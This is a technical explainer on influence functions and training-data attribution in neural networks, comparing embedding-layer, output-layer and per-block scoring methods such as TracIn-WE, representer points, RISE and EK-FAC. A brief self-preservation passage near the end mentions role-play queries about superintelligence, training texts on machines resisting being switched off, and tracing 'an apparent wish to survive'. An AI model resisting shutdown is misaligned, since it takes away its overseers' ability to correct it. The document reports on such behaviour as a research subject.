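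A second example comes from a classifier of toxic comments. One training comment, labeled non-toxic, complains that someone is "too lazy to fix tags" and later says "end it". Its score for a toxic comment that calls someone "too lazy to remember anything" was −9.2, of which "lazy" contributed −7.6. Its score for another toxic comment, which mentions "the lazy days of summer" and tells the reader to end their life, was −3.45, of which "lazy" contributed only −0.25 and "end" contributed −3.12. A count of shared words could not show that "lazy" contributed much more to the first score than to the second.

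These examples show that embedding gradients can reflect context, but there are only a few, and Yeh and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

### Start and end tokens

BERT adds a special token at the start of every text and another at the end. Any two texts therefore share at least these two tokens, so their score can be nonzero even if they have no words in common. Because attention in BERT runs in both directions, the gradients at these tokens can reflect the whole text.

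Yeh and colleagues reworded three of their sentence pairs to remove the shared words. The start and end tokens contributed 1.15 to the score between the pair about the annoying man and the pair about boring books, but −0.05 to the score between the pair about the annoying man and the pair about the piano player.

A start token acts much like a bias, because its activation factor is 1 for every pair of texts. It can also act this way in GPT-style models, because later positions attend to it. If nothing follows an end token, its upstream gradient is zero, so it can't act like a bias.

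### Cancellation and the bias

Yeh and colleagues proposed the embedding layer because they suspected that other weights add misleading scores. During training, many examples may push a weight strongly in opposite directions and leave it almost where it was. Each of these examples has a large gradient there, and so a large score, although the weight hardly contributed to what the model learned. They call this cancellation and measure it for a group of weights W by the ratio

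C(W) = Σ_c Σ_i η_c ‖∇_W L(zᵢ, θ_c)‖ / Σ_c ‖W_{c+1} − W_c‖,

where c numbers the saved checkpoints and i the training examples. The numerator adds up the lengths of all the individual pushes, and the denominator adds up how far the weights moved between checkpoints. If one example pushes a single weight up by 5 and another pushes it down by 4, the weight moves by 1 and the ratio is 9. If both push it up, the ratio is 1. In practice the ratio also depends on the batch size and on how much training happens between checkpoints, so it is best used to compare weights within one network.

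Biases are especially prone to cancellation because their activation is always 1. Suppose a classifier initially gives every film review a 0.5 probability of being positive. Its upstream gradient is −0.5 for a positive review and +0.5 for a negative one. Two positive reviews contain "good" and two negative ones contain "bad", and each word has its own weight. Only the positive reviews contribute to the gradient for the "good" weight, so it sums to −1. All four reviews contribute to the bias gradient, which sums to 0, so the bias doesn't change.

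The bias still adds (−0.5)(−0.5) = 0.25 to the score of any two positive reviews, whatever words they contain, and −0.25 to the score of any two reviews with opposite labels. It separates training examples by label and error size, but does not indicate which positive review resembles the query. Weights and biases differ in a similar way in deeper layers, because a ReLU sets many activations to zero and the weights attached to them then get no gradient.

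Yeh and colleagues measured the ratio in a small convolutional network, which slides filters over neighbouring words. They trained it to sort AG News articles into four topics, and it reached 87% accuracy. The ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. Of the network's 21,222 parameters outside the embedding layer, only 102 were biases. Their gradients added up to slightly more than those of the weights, although the biases changed only about a sixth as much.

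A score can be correct even when the ratio is high. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero at every weight, and the influence function is derived from that condition. Removing one of two opposing examples would also move the weight, because its gradient would no longer offset the other's. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether cancellation harms a ranking.

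### Testing layers by case deletion

Yeh and colleagues used a test called case deletion. For each query, they removed the k training examples with the highest scores, retrained the model, and recorded how much its output for the query's correct class changed. If the scores are right, the output should fall. They then did the same with the k examples that had the most negative scores, which should make the output rise. They averaged each change over several values of k to get two deletion scores.

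Removing a group of training examples suits this purpose better than removing one, since fixing a wrong prediction often requires changing several. Researchers also average over repeated training runs, because a prediction can change by chance from one run to the next.

On the AG News network, leaving the biases out of TracIn improved both deletion scores. Removing helpful examples lowered the output by 0.065 instead of 0.036, and removing harmful ones raised it by 0.046 instead of 0.011. The paper's text swaps the names of the two measures here, but its table shows which is which. Yeh and colleagues left biases out of all their later experiments.

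They then calculated TracIn from one layer at a time. The gradient cosine in the table is the average cosine between the gradients of two different examples.

| Layer | Gradient cosine | Cancellation ratio | Output change, helpful removed | Output change, harmful removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (embedding) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
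| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The two early layers gave much better scores than the two late ones. When the scores came from the last layer, removing the supposedly harmful examples even lowered the output. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to "shared logic", meaning that later layers represent many examples with the same features, so the examples' gradients become more alike and their influences cancel more.

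The first layer's lead is narrower than this explanation suggests. It almost tied with the second layer when helpful examples were removed, and with all layers together when harmful ones were removed. The first layer's gradient cosine is also low partly because words that appear in only one of two articles add to the gradients' lengths but not to their inner product. Results from four layers of one small network can't show whether the embedding layer did well because its gradients cancel less or because matching words helps sort news by topic.

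### TracIn-WE on BERT

The main experiments used BERT models fine-tuned on three tasks. For toxic comments and AG News, Yeh and colleagues trained a small BERT on 50,000 texts and removed between 10 and 100 of them at a time, retraining ten times for each setting. For MNLI, which has 433,000 sentence pairs and the same task as the "not" examples, they used BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and removed up to 5,000 pairs. They used 40 queries for toxic comments, 100 for AG News and 30 for MNLI.

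A score without embedding gradients was tested to find out how much word matching alone explains. It multiplies the inner product of the two prediction errors by TF-IDF similarity, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The embedding scores for MNLI use only the ten largest gradients per text.

| Task | Examples removed | Last-layer TracIn | Word overlap × errors | TracIn-WE |
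|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Helpful | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.100 |
| Toxic comments | Harmful | 0.023 | 0.063 | 0.149 |
| AG News | Helpful | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.166 |
| AG News | Harmful | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.130 |
| MNLI | Helpful | 0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198 |
| MNLI | Harmful | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.169 |

Yeh and colleagues claim a gain of 4 to 10 times over existing methods, all of which they applied to the last layer. The table shows gains of about 4.6 to 8 times over last-layer TracIn, except on MNLI, where the last layer's score has the wrong sign.

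Word overlap accounts for part of this gain. On toxic comments and AG News, the simple TF-IDF score clearly beat the last layer, and TracIn-WE improved on TF-IDF by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.4. On MNLI, where one negation can reverse the answer, word overlap had almost no effect but TracIn-WE worked well. This is the best evidence that the embedding gradients carry information about meaning. The start and end tokens alone didn't supply this information, at least on toxic comments. A score from only those two tokens gave 0.016 and 0.014 there, so removing its "helpful" examples did not lower the output.

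The results were weaker with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. On toxic comments, TracIn-WE scored −0.030 and 0.033, and last-layer TracIn scored 0.001 and 0.003. The standard deviations were between 0.014 and 0.022, so these gains are not much larger than the noise. The BERT comparison also omits the layers between the embedding layer and the last layer.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could help correct the toxicity model's mistakes. For each of 40 comments that the model had misclassified by a modest margin, they removed the 50 training examples ranked most harmful to the prediction and retrained. Removing the examples chosen by TracIn-WE's top-ten version corrected the mistake 73% of the time. Last-layer influence functions corrected it 33% of the time, barely better than the 30% from retraining without removing anything. Using the embedding scores to replace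 only the most harmful word in each of the 200 most harmful training comments corrected it 70% of the time.

### Texts with few words in common

TracIn-WE may miss a training text that makes the same point as the query in different words. To test this, Yeh and colleagues limited the search for each toxic-comment query to the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap, and froze the embedding layer during training. TracIn-WE scored −0.018 and 0.026, compared with −0.006 and 0.010 for last-layer TracIn. When they excluded the start and end tokens and other common tokens, TracIn-WE's scores were close to zero (0.003 and 0.001), so nearly all of the signal came from those tokens.

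When Yeh and colleagues let the embeddings train as usual, no method worked. TracIn-WE's scores were 0.002 and −0.003. They suggest that training can move the vectors of two similar words apart, so that what the model learns about one no longer carries over to the other. These 5,000 comments may also have had little influence on the queries for any method to find.

In the frozen version, training never changes the embedding weights, so an update can't affect the query through them, and the embedding layer's true contribution is zero. TracIn-WE still found influential comments because its gradients pass through the upper layers, which did change. Its success shows that embedding gradients usefully summarize how the model processes a text, but not that the influence itself acts through the embedding layer. The same caution applies to the title's claim that the first layer is better than the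 last.

### Language models and tied embeddings

Yeh and colleagues limit their findings on cancellation to models trained as a whole to produce a single classification score. They say the findings may not hold for generative tasks or when only the last layer is fine-tuned. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute the general claim after testing models with up to 7 billion parameters.

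The word filter is weaker for long texts because a 1,000-token training text and a 100-token query will usually share many common words and punctuation marks, each with an activation factor of 1. These tokens occur in nearly every text, so they behave much like biases.

Many language models, like GPT-2, also share one matrix between the embedding and output layers, a practice called weight tying. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, worked out what this does to training. At each position, a separate embedding matrix gets a gradient only for the current token, while a separate output matrix gets one for every token in the vocabulary. In a tied matrix the two add up, so over a whole text the gradient for the vector of token k is

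g_k = Σ_{t: w_t = k} δ_t + Σ_t r_{t,k} h_t,

where w_t is the token at position t, h_t is the final hidden state there and r_{t,k} is the prediction error for token k. The first sum is zero if the text doesn't contain k, but the second almost never is, because the model gives every token at least a tiny probability. The matrix's score is the sum of g_k·g′_k over the whole vocabulary, so two texts with no token in common can still have a score far from zero.

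The output part can dominate the inner product. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and recorded the two parts of the tied matrix's gradient separately. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output part accounted for about 70% of their combined length. If the training text and the query both have gradients in this 7:3 proportion, and their gradients are equally well aligned in both parts, the output part contributes more than five times as much to the inner product as the embedding part. The measurement covers only the start of one training run, so the proportion may differ in a finished model.

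The BERT classifiers avoided this problem because their classification layer had its own weights. For a tied language model, one can calculate TracIn-WE from only the upstream gradients at the embedding layer, leaving out the second sum. This restores the match on shared tokens but ignores much of how training changes the matrix. The choice arises mostly with smaller models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as families that tie their embeddings, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as models that do not.

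## The output layer: final hidden states and prediction errors

At the other end of the network, the output layer's matrix W has the final hidden state h as its activation and the prediction error vector r as its upstream gradient, so a pair of tokens contributes

(h·h′)(r·r′).

Both factors are available after a forward pass. The model computes the final hidden state h to make its prediction, and the prediction error r depends only on the predicted probabilities and the correct token, which is already in the text. At every lower layer, computing the upstream gradient requires a backward pass through the layers above.

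The embedding layer matches the tokens that the model reads, but in the output layer, with a large vocabulary, r·r′ depends mostly on whether the correct next token is the same in both places. If the model spreads its probability over many tokens, r is close to −1 at the correct token and close to 0 elsewhere, so r·r′ is about 1 when the two positions have the same correct token and about 0 otherwise. Shared mistakes also increase r·r′. If the model gives the same wrong token a probability of 0.7 in both places, that token adds 0.49.

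K-FAC is awkward at this layer because its gradient matrix S has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, S has 2.5 billion entries. Without K-FAC's correction, matches on frequent next tokens, such as commas, keep their full weight.

### Representer points

Last-layer scores became the usual choice for classifiers because they need little computation. A classifier with ten classes has a small last layer, and once the lower layers are frozen, fitting that layer is a convex problem. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour and Wallace, 2021) points out that influence functions for the whole network can require a prohibitive amount of computation even when approximated. Researchers also use classification heads to filter noisy training data, as described in the section on choosing layers.

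An early method of this kind came from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose training minimises the average loss over n examples plus a penalty λ‖W‖² on the last layer's weights. At a stationary point the gradient for W is zero:

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢhᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0, so W = −(1/2λn) Σᵢ rᵢhᵢᵀ.

The last layer is therefore a sum of the training examples' own gradients. Multiplying it by a query's hidden state h′ gives the query's class scores:

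Wh′ = Σᵢ αᵢ(hᵢ·h′), with αᵢ = −rᵢ/(2λn).

Each term is one training example's contribution, called its representer value. If a training image has the error (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3), hᵢ·h′ is 2 and 2λn is 100, the image adds 0.016 to the query's score for class 1 and subtracts 0.010 from the score for class 2 and 0.006 from the score for class 3. The representer values add up to the exact prediction, whereas an influence score estimates a change. This is possible because the penalty keeps the weights small, which leaves some error on the training data after training.

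The negative contributions can explain mistakes. One image classifier mislabelled 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most lowered the antelope score. These four images contained antelopes but were labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues compared representer values with influence functions on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, applying both to the last layer. Fitting that layer took about seven seconds, and computing the representer values for one image then took 0.10 seconds. Influence functions took 267 seconds. They also gave more than 30% of the test images a score of exactly zero for every training image, which can happen because the loss is almost flat when the model is confident.

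The decomposition requires a very accurate stationary point and the right penalty. For a model trained without the penalty, Yeh, Kim and colleagues refit the last layer to reproduce the original model's predictions. rᵢ is then the difference between the refitted and original predictions, so it no longer measures the error on the training label.

The method's more basic limit is that it depends only on the final layer's representation, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes. Training examples also shaped the lower layers that produce h, but the sum does not include this influence.

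### Where the gradient is largest

The last layer of a language model is large. In Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, it has 103 million weights, and saving its gradients for 5,000 texts at 16-bit precision would take 959 gigabytes. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that it is the best layer to score. Their method, RISE, compresses the final hidden states and the prediction errors separately and needs no backward pass.

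Their first argument concerns gradient energy, a layer's share of the squared length of the whole gradient. At the output layer, the gradient's squared length for one token is ‖r‖²‖h‖². On web text, the energy of the Pythia and OLMo models peaked sharply at the output layer, while each transformer layer held a few percent. The peak grew with model size, reaching 27.8 times the energy of the average transformer layer in OLMo-32B. Fine-tuning barely changed these profiles.

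Even with a ratio of 27.8, the output layer can hold less than half of the energy, because there are many transformer layers. Ran and colleagues put its share at about 30% in typical large models.

They explain the growing ratio with a bound based on three assumptions. The squared length of the activations is at most C_x in every transformer layer, and that of the final hidden state is at least C_h. Going down through the network, the average squared length of the upstream gradient shrinks by at least a factor κ² per layer, with κ below 1. The energies of the L layers then form a shrinking series whose sum stays bounded, so their average falls roughly as 1/L. The gradient that enters the top of this series is Wᵀr, whose length is at most ‖W‖‖r‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. Combining these steps gives

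output-layer energy / average layer energy ≥ (C_h/C_x) · L(1 − κ²) / (‖W‖²(1 − κ^(2L))).

The effect of depth depends heavily on κ. At κ = 0.9, the part of the bound that contains L and κ rises from 2.2 for 10 layers to 11.4 for 60. At κ = 0.99, it rises only from 1.1 to 1.7. Transformers add each layer's output to the token's vector, which gives the gradient a direct path to earlier layers, so it may not shrink much. The proof also treats each transformer layer as a single weight matrix, although each contains several.

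Part of the drop may happen when the error r is multiplied by Wᵀ. In Pythia-1B, this step turns an error with 50,304 entries into a gradient with 2,048, so most directions of r never reach the lower layers. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that the discarded part had 95% to 99% of the length of r across five families of language models. Because the two parts are at right angles, the surviving part had about 14% to 31% of the length of r.

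Godey and Artzi argue that this loss makes training much less efficient. Murugan (2026) tested the claim in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* by restricting only the gradient that enters the transformer, and reports that the experiments do not establish that the normal projection is harmful. This dispute matters less for influence scores than the measurement that the output layer's gradient contains the whole error while lower layers receive a small part of it.

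### Why energy is a weak guide

Gradient energy depends on how scale is divided between a model's weights and activations. If we double every final hidden state and halve W, the predictions stay the same, but the output layer's gradient rᵢhᵢᵀ doubles and its energy quadruples. If the layer had 30% of the total energy before, it would now have 63%. Halving the hidden states and doubling W would also leave the predictions unchanged, but would reduce the layer's share from 30% to about 10%.

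Undamped K-FAC removes this dependence because the matrix A grows with the square of the activations and A⁻¹ cancels the change. The optimiser also matters, because a layer with larger gradients receives larger updates under plain gradient descent, while Adam's scaling removes most of this difference.

Even with a fixed parameterisation, energy does not determine ranking. Energy is the inner product of an example's gradient with itself, while a ranking depends on how inner products with the query vary across training examples. A large component that all examples share raises the energy without helping to distinguish them. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated energy does not guarantee useful retrieval. Grosse and colleagues found influence spread fairly evenly over the MLP layers of a 52-billion-parameter model, as the next section describes.

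### Hidden-state similarity over depth

To check that final hidden states distinguish between texts, Ran and colleagues computed, for each layer, the cosine similarity of every pair of hidden states from 1,000 token positions. They measured how well a layer distinguishes contexts by the variance of these similarities. If every pair has a cosine near 0.9, for example, the activation factor can hardly change a ranking.

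In the Pythia and OLMo models, the variance fell in the middle layers and recovered near the last one. This U-shaped pattern persisted after fine-tuning on three datasets.

This supports using the final hidden state instead of one from the middle, but only for plain cosines. Hidden states that share one large common direction have high cosine similarity to one another, but reweighting by A⁻¹ might make them easier to tell apart.

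Variance also doesn't predict which layer retrieves the right texts. When Ran and colleagues used hidden-state similarity alone to find training texts containing a fixed trigger word, the best layer in Pythia-1B and Pythia-2.8B was layer 1, not the final layer. Layer 1 probably still represents the trigger word directly because it is so close to the input.

### Two ways to compare errors

The product r·r′ treats "cat" and "kitten" as no more alike than "cat" and "bank". RISE therefore adds a second comparison based on

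g = Wᵀr.

Each row of W is a vector for one output token. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives the average of these vectors under the model's predicted probabilities, minus the vector of the correct token. The inner product of two such errors is

g·g′ = rᵀ(WWᵀ)r′,

where WWᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of token vectors. Errors on different tokens can now match if their vectors are similar.

Take a vocabulary of "cat", "kitten" and "bank" with the vectors (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1). In two places the model predicts (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so it wrongly favours "bank". The correct token is "cat" in the query and "kitten" in the training text, so

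r′ = (−0.8, 0.2, 0.6) and r = (0.2, −0.8, 0.6).

The two prediction errors have an inner product of only 0.04. Multiplying them by Wᵀ gives g′ = (−0.62, 0.62) and g = (−0.52, 0.52), which point in exactly the same direction. Moving the hidden state away from "bank" and towards the two words for cats would reduce both errors.

The vector g is also the gradient that the output layer passes to the layer below. The score from the output layer's own gradient is (h·h′)(r·r′) alone, so it doesn't include RISE's second channel, (h·h′)(g·g′). That channel would be the exact score of an extra square matrix between the final hidden state and W, if the model had one and it left the hidden state unchanged. The channel combines the output layer's activation with the upstream gradient of the layers beneath it, so a good result for RISE can't be credited to the output layer alone.

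Ran and colleagues illustrate the channels with the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket" and seven candidates scored by Pythia-410M. The table gives shortened versions of the candidates.

| Candidate | Rank with r | Rank with g |
|---|---|---|
| Cat sleeps on blanket | 1 | 2 |
| Kitten napping on throw | 2 | 1 |
| Tabby dozed on quilt | 3 | 3 |
| Sleepy cat, blanket ad | 4 | 5 |
| Cat food, blanket orders | 5 | 6 |
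| Feline dozing on coverlet | 6 | 4 |
| Stock market crashed | 7 | 7 |

The second channel moves the paraphrase about a feline on a coverlet above two texts that share words with the query but not its meaning. The first channel already ranked two other paraphrases near the top, perhaps because both channels include the similarity of the hidden states. With only one query and seven candidates, this example illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

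A larger comparison used Pythia-1B to find medical texts among financial ones. Ran and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. For lists of 100 texts, the area was 0.777 with the r channel, 0.880 with the g channel and 0.872 with both. In this test, adding the output layer's own gradient (the r channel) to the g channel did not improve the ranking.

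### From two channels to one score

For each token, RISE keeps only the entries of r for the most likely tokens and the correct one. This loses little because the inner product depends on squared errors. In tests, the top 128 tokens and the correct one made up about 0.24% of the vocabulary but retained 99.6% of the squared length of r. RISE then shortens r, g and h with CountSketch, which randomly assigns each entry to one of a few totals and adds it with a random sign. This preserves inner products on average.

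Finally, RISE scales each shortened vector to length 1. Apart from compression errors and overall scaling, the score is

Σ_t Σ_u cos(h_t, h′_u) · [0.7 cos(r_t, r′_u) + cos(g_t, g′_u)].

This step removes the sizes of the errors and hidden states, so the high gradient energy that motivated the choice of layer does not directly affect the score.

For 5,000 texts and Pythia-1B, RISE built its index in 44 seconds and needed 61 megabytes. RapidIn, which compresses gradients from the whole model with random projections, took 27 minutes and 1.6 gigabytes. On OLMo-3-32B, RISE took about five minutes, while RapidIn ran out of memory. Ran and colleagues also derive a bound that suggests RISE has 10 to 15 times less compression noise than TracIn with random projections. However, that noise is measured relative to the output layer's influence, so the bound does not cover the error from leaving out the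 rest of the model.

### Retrieval results

Ran and colleagues tested RISE on three collections of 5,000 texts. In the first, 438 texts contained the trigger "howdy!", and so did the queries. The second mixed 500 medical texts with financial ones, and the third, called Brain Rot, mixed 500 well-written texts with junk from the web. They ran each test twice, once with a model fine-tuned on the collection and once with a model that had never trained on it, and averaged the results.

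The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for Pythia-6.9B. The last two rows are averages of the reported results for two text-only methods, similarity of text embeddings from a separate model and BM25.

| Method | Howdy | Finance–medical | Brain Rot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.998 | 0.909 | 0.830 | 0.912 |
| RapidIn | 0.475 | 0.881 | 0.854 | 0.737 |
| TrackStar | 0.795 | 0.925 | 0.476 | 0.732 |
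| Text embeddings | 0.349 | 0.968 | 0.590 | 0.636 |
| BM25 | 0.270 | 0.921 | 0.518 | 0.570 |

RISE has the best overall score but leads only on the trigger word. TrackStar does better on the medical texts, and RapidIn does better on Brain Rot. Both text-only methods, which don't use the model under study, also beat RISE on the medical texts.

Almost all of RISE's overall lead over RapidIn comes from the Howdy task, which is unusually well suited to comparing prediction errors. Every relevant text has a position where the correct next token is the first token of the same trigger, so the errors there point in much the same direction. Few of the behaviours researchers want to trace depend on one fixed word.

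The overall scores also average results from two models, one fine-tuned on the texts and one that had never seen them. RapidIn scored 0.85 on Howdy with the fine-tuned model and 0.10 with the other. Only the fine-tuned model's behaviour can be traced to these texts. For that model alone, the average over the three tasks is 0.92 for RISE and 0.87 for RapidIn, a much smaller gap than in the overall scores.

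Ran and colleagues did these comparisons themselves and chose the settings for the competing methods. They used TrackStar with a projection size of 16 and without its curvature correction or normalisation. For Pythia-1B on Brain Rot, adding the correction and doubling the projection size raised TrackStar's score for the top five texts from 0.527 to 0.694, compared with 0.847 for RISE. The correction lowered TrackStar's scores on the other two tasks.

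EK-FAC came closer to RISE on a smaller model. With Pythia-160M on Brain Rot, EK-FAC scored 0.816 for the top ten texts and RISE scored 0.849.

RISE's results were much weaker in a larger search. When it searched about a million web documents, 464 of which contained the trigger, 5.9% of its top ten results were correct, compared with 3.0% for BM25. In the top 100, BM25 did better, with 5.2% correct compared with 3.4% for RISE.

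### Selecting training data

In another experiment, Ran and colleagues used OLMo-3-32B to score a pool of 5,000 well-written texts and 45,000 junk texts against 200 well-written queries. For each method, they then trained Pythia-1B further on the 5,000 highest-ranked texts, going through them 20 times. Purity is the percentage of selected texts that were well written. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how badly the model predicts text. RULER-CWE tests whether a model can find the most common words in a long text, and ARC-Challenge consists of science questions.

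| Selection | Purity | Perplexity, well-written text | RULER-CWE | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 36.71 | 2.14% | 26.88% |
| Random | 10.3% | 126.65 | 1.23% | 28.33% |
| Text embeddings | 54.0% | 12.62 | 1.80% | 27.13% |
| BM25 | 63.8% | 7.50 | 2.34% | 27.30% |
| TrackStar | 65.1% | 6.63 | 2.54% | 26.37% |
| RISE | 87.6% | 2.33 | 4.10% | 26.62% |

RISE selected the purest data, and the resulting model predicted well-written text best. It also had the highest RULER-CWE score, though still a very low one. On ARC-Challenge, it scored slightly below the untrained baseline, and the model trained on randomly selected data scored highest.

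Across all five selections, perplexity on well-written text falls as purity rises. A classifier trained to recognise good writing might therefore work as well as RISE, and the experiment does not show that RISE identifies which well-written texts help most.

### A test by retraining

One experiment in the paper did measure influence on the trained model. Ran and colleagues retrained Pythia-1B on 128 random halves of a 2,000-text Brain Rot collection, three times each, and checked how well each method's scores predicted which halves gave better results on the queries. The linear datamodeling score in the table is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes.

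| Method | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.204 | 0.188 to 0.222 |
| TrackStar, whole model | 0.178 | 0.161 to 0.195 |
| Final hidden-state similarity | 0.146 | 0.132 to 0.161 |
| TrackStar, output layer only | 0.053 | 0.035 to 0.072 |
| Random | 0.011 | −0.008 to 0.029 |

Although the output layer had the most gradient energy, using only that layer reduced TrackStar's score by 70%, to well below that of hidden-state similarity alone. RISE did slightly better than whole-model TrackStar, but their intervals overlap and neither method predicted the outcomes well.

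RISE differs from output-layer TrackStar mainly in scaling every token's factors to length 1 and adding the comparison of g. The retraining test did not isolate the effect of each change. Repeating the test with only RISE's r channel would show how much of RISE's accuracy comes from the output layer's own gradient and how much from the error passed down to the layers below.

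## How influence is spread across the layers

The transformer blocks sit between the embedding layer and the output layer and hold most of a large model's weights. Grosse and colleagues were the first to measure how influence is spread across these blocks in a language model with billions of parameters. Before that, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million parameters.

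They used a 52-billion-parameter model and computed EK-FAC scores for the MLP weights only. An EK-FAC score is a sum of terms, one per layer, so each layer's share is its own term. For each of 50 randomly chosen queries, they took the 500 training sequences with the highest total scores, 25,000 in all. They divided the layers from bottom to top into nine groups and averaged each group's contribution. The nine averages were almost equal.

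Individual queries looked very different. The table shows where influence was concentrated for different kinds of query, based on the top 50 sequences for each query.

| Kind of query | Example | 52 billion parameters | 810 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | What inflation is measured with | Upper layers | Upper layers |
| Memorised quote | Tolstoy's line about happy families | Upper layers | Upper layers |
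| Mathematics and code | A word problem, a binary search | Middle layers | No clear pattern |
| Translation | English to Mandarin | Middle layers | Middle layers |
| Role-play | An AI assistant rejects a deal between its own modules | Mostly middle, some lower and upper | Mostly middle, with two exceptions |

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the smaller model has no clear pattern for mathematics and code because it generalises less well there. For the word problem about selling clips, one of its highest-ranked training texts was a legal document about the clips that secure a lift.

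These patterns come from heat maps of 16 queries, with only a few queries of each kind. For each of three role-play queries, some of the 500 most influential training texts acted mainly through lower layers and others mainly through upper ones.

### Scoring with a third of the layers

Grosse and colleagues also asked which texts would rank first if only some of the layers counted. They took the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for a query and ranked them again using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. One query gave the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index". The top texts were:

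- **Upper third:** an explanation of how India measures retail inflation with its Consumer Price Index.
- **Middle third:** a guide to economic indicators such as the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence, which never mentions the Consumer Price Index.
- **Lower third:** a report on the US Consumer Price Index for July 2018.

A role-play query about superintelligence gave a similar result. The top text for the upper layers was about companies that "survive and thrive", a phrase from the completion. The top text for the lower layers was about fake "superintelligent video". The top text for the middle layers was about machines that resist being switched off because they couldn't achieve their purpose if they were off. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a short summary of the study, describes the top and bottom layers as capturing detailed wording and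 the middle layers as capturing themes.

The lower blocks are close to the embedding layer, which matches the tokens the model reads, and the upper blocks are close to the output layer, which mostly matches the tokens that come next. This may be why both favour shared words. In a completion with several tokens, such as "the Consumer Price Index", the earlier tokens are input for the later ones, so a text that repeats the phrase can match at both the input and the output. In the middle layers, activations and upstream gradients are less closely tied to particular tokens.

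An abstract match is not always more useful. The guide to economic indicators shares the query's topic but doesn't contain the answer, so it is very unlikely to have taught the model that answer. The upper-layer ranking may therefore be better for finding the source of a fact, though the middle layers may reveal more about a general tendency, such as an apparent wish to survive.

Grosse and colleagues relate the middle-layer results to earlier work that located knowledge in the middle layers of language models. But in their heat maps, influence on simple factual queries appears in the upper layers. The two findings need not conflict, because the weights a model uses to recall a fact may differ from those that one more training text would change most.

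### What it means for a layer to dominate

Saying that one layer dominates can mean that it has the largest share of the total score, the largest gradients or the largest effect on the ranking. These can be three different layers. The table gives an example from an invented network, with the scores of three training texts for one query.

| Training text | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
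| A | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 5 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Layer 1 gives every text the same score, so it contributes all of the summed score but doesn't affect the ranking. Layer 2's scores cancel, so it adds nothing to the sum, but it alone determines the ranking. Suppose layer 3's gradients are at right angles to the query's, and each text's gradient has a squared length of 100 at that layer and at most 1 at the other two. Layer 3 then has nearly all of the gradient energy but affects neither the sum nor the ranking.

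Grosse and colleagues measured each layer's share of the total score, averaged over the top texts, rather than its energy. They also left out the output layer, so their results don't contradict the previous section's finding that this layer has the most energy.

Dixon and colleagues also split EK-FAC scores over MLP weights by block. They use the scores to decide which example texts should count most when they steer a model's activations towards a concept. They deliberately discard each block's share of the total by subtracting the block's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. In the invented network, this would reduce layer 1's scores to zero and leave layer 2's in a clear order. The method can then emphasise different texts at different depths, but the standardised scores no longer show which depth contributes most.

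### How reweighting evens out the layers

The even average in the 52-billion-parameter model partly follows from the curvature matrix. Consider a layer with n weights, and let g be its gradient for a text whose correct tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions. The layer's block of the curvature matrix, G_ℓ, is the average of ggᵀ over such gradients. If G_ℓ is invertible, the average influence of a text on itself through this layer is

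E[gᵀG_ℓ⁻¹g] = E[tr(G_ℓ⁻¹ggᵀ)] = tr(G_ℓ⁻¹G_ℓ) = n.

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and G_ℓ⁻¹G_ℓ is the identity matrix, which has n ones on its diagonal. The average self-influence therefore equals n, the number of weights in the layer, whatever the size of its gradients. Without curvature, it would be E[gᵀg] = tr(G_ℓ), the layer's average gradient energy. If two layers have the same number of weights but one has gradients ten times as long, that layer's average self-influence is 100 times the other's without curvature and equal to it with curvature.

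The blocks of a transformer have the same structure, so their MLPs have the same number of weights. Undamped reweighting would give each MLP the same average self-influence.

Damping lowers n to an effective number of weights:

E[gᵀ(G_ℓ + λI)⁻¹g] = Σᵢ Λᵢ/(Λᵢ + λ),

where Λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G_ℓ. A direction counts almost fully if its eigenvalue is far above λ and hardly at all if it is far below. The formula also holds exactly for EK-FAC, because EK-FAC fits its eigenvalues to these same gradients.

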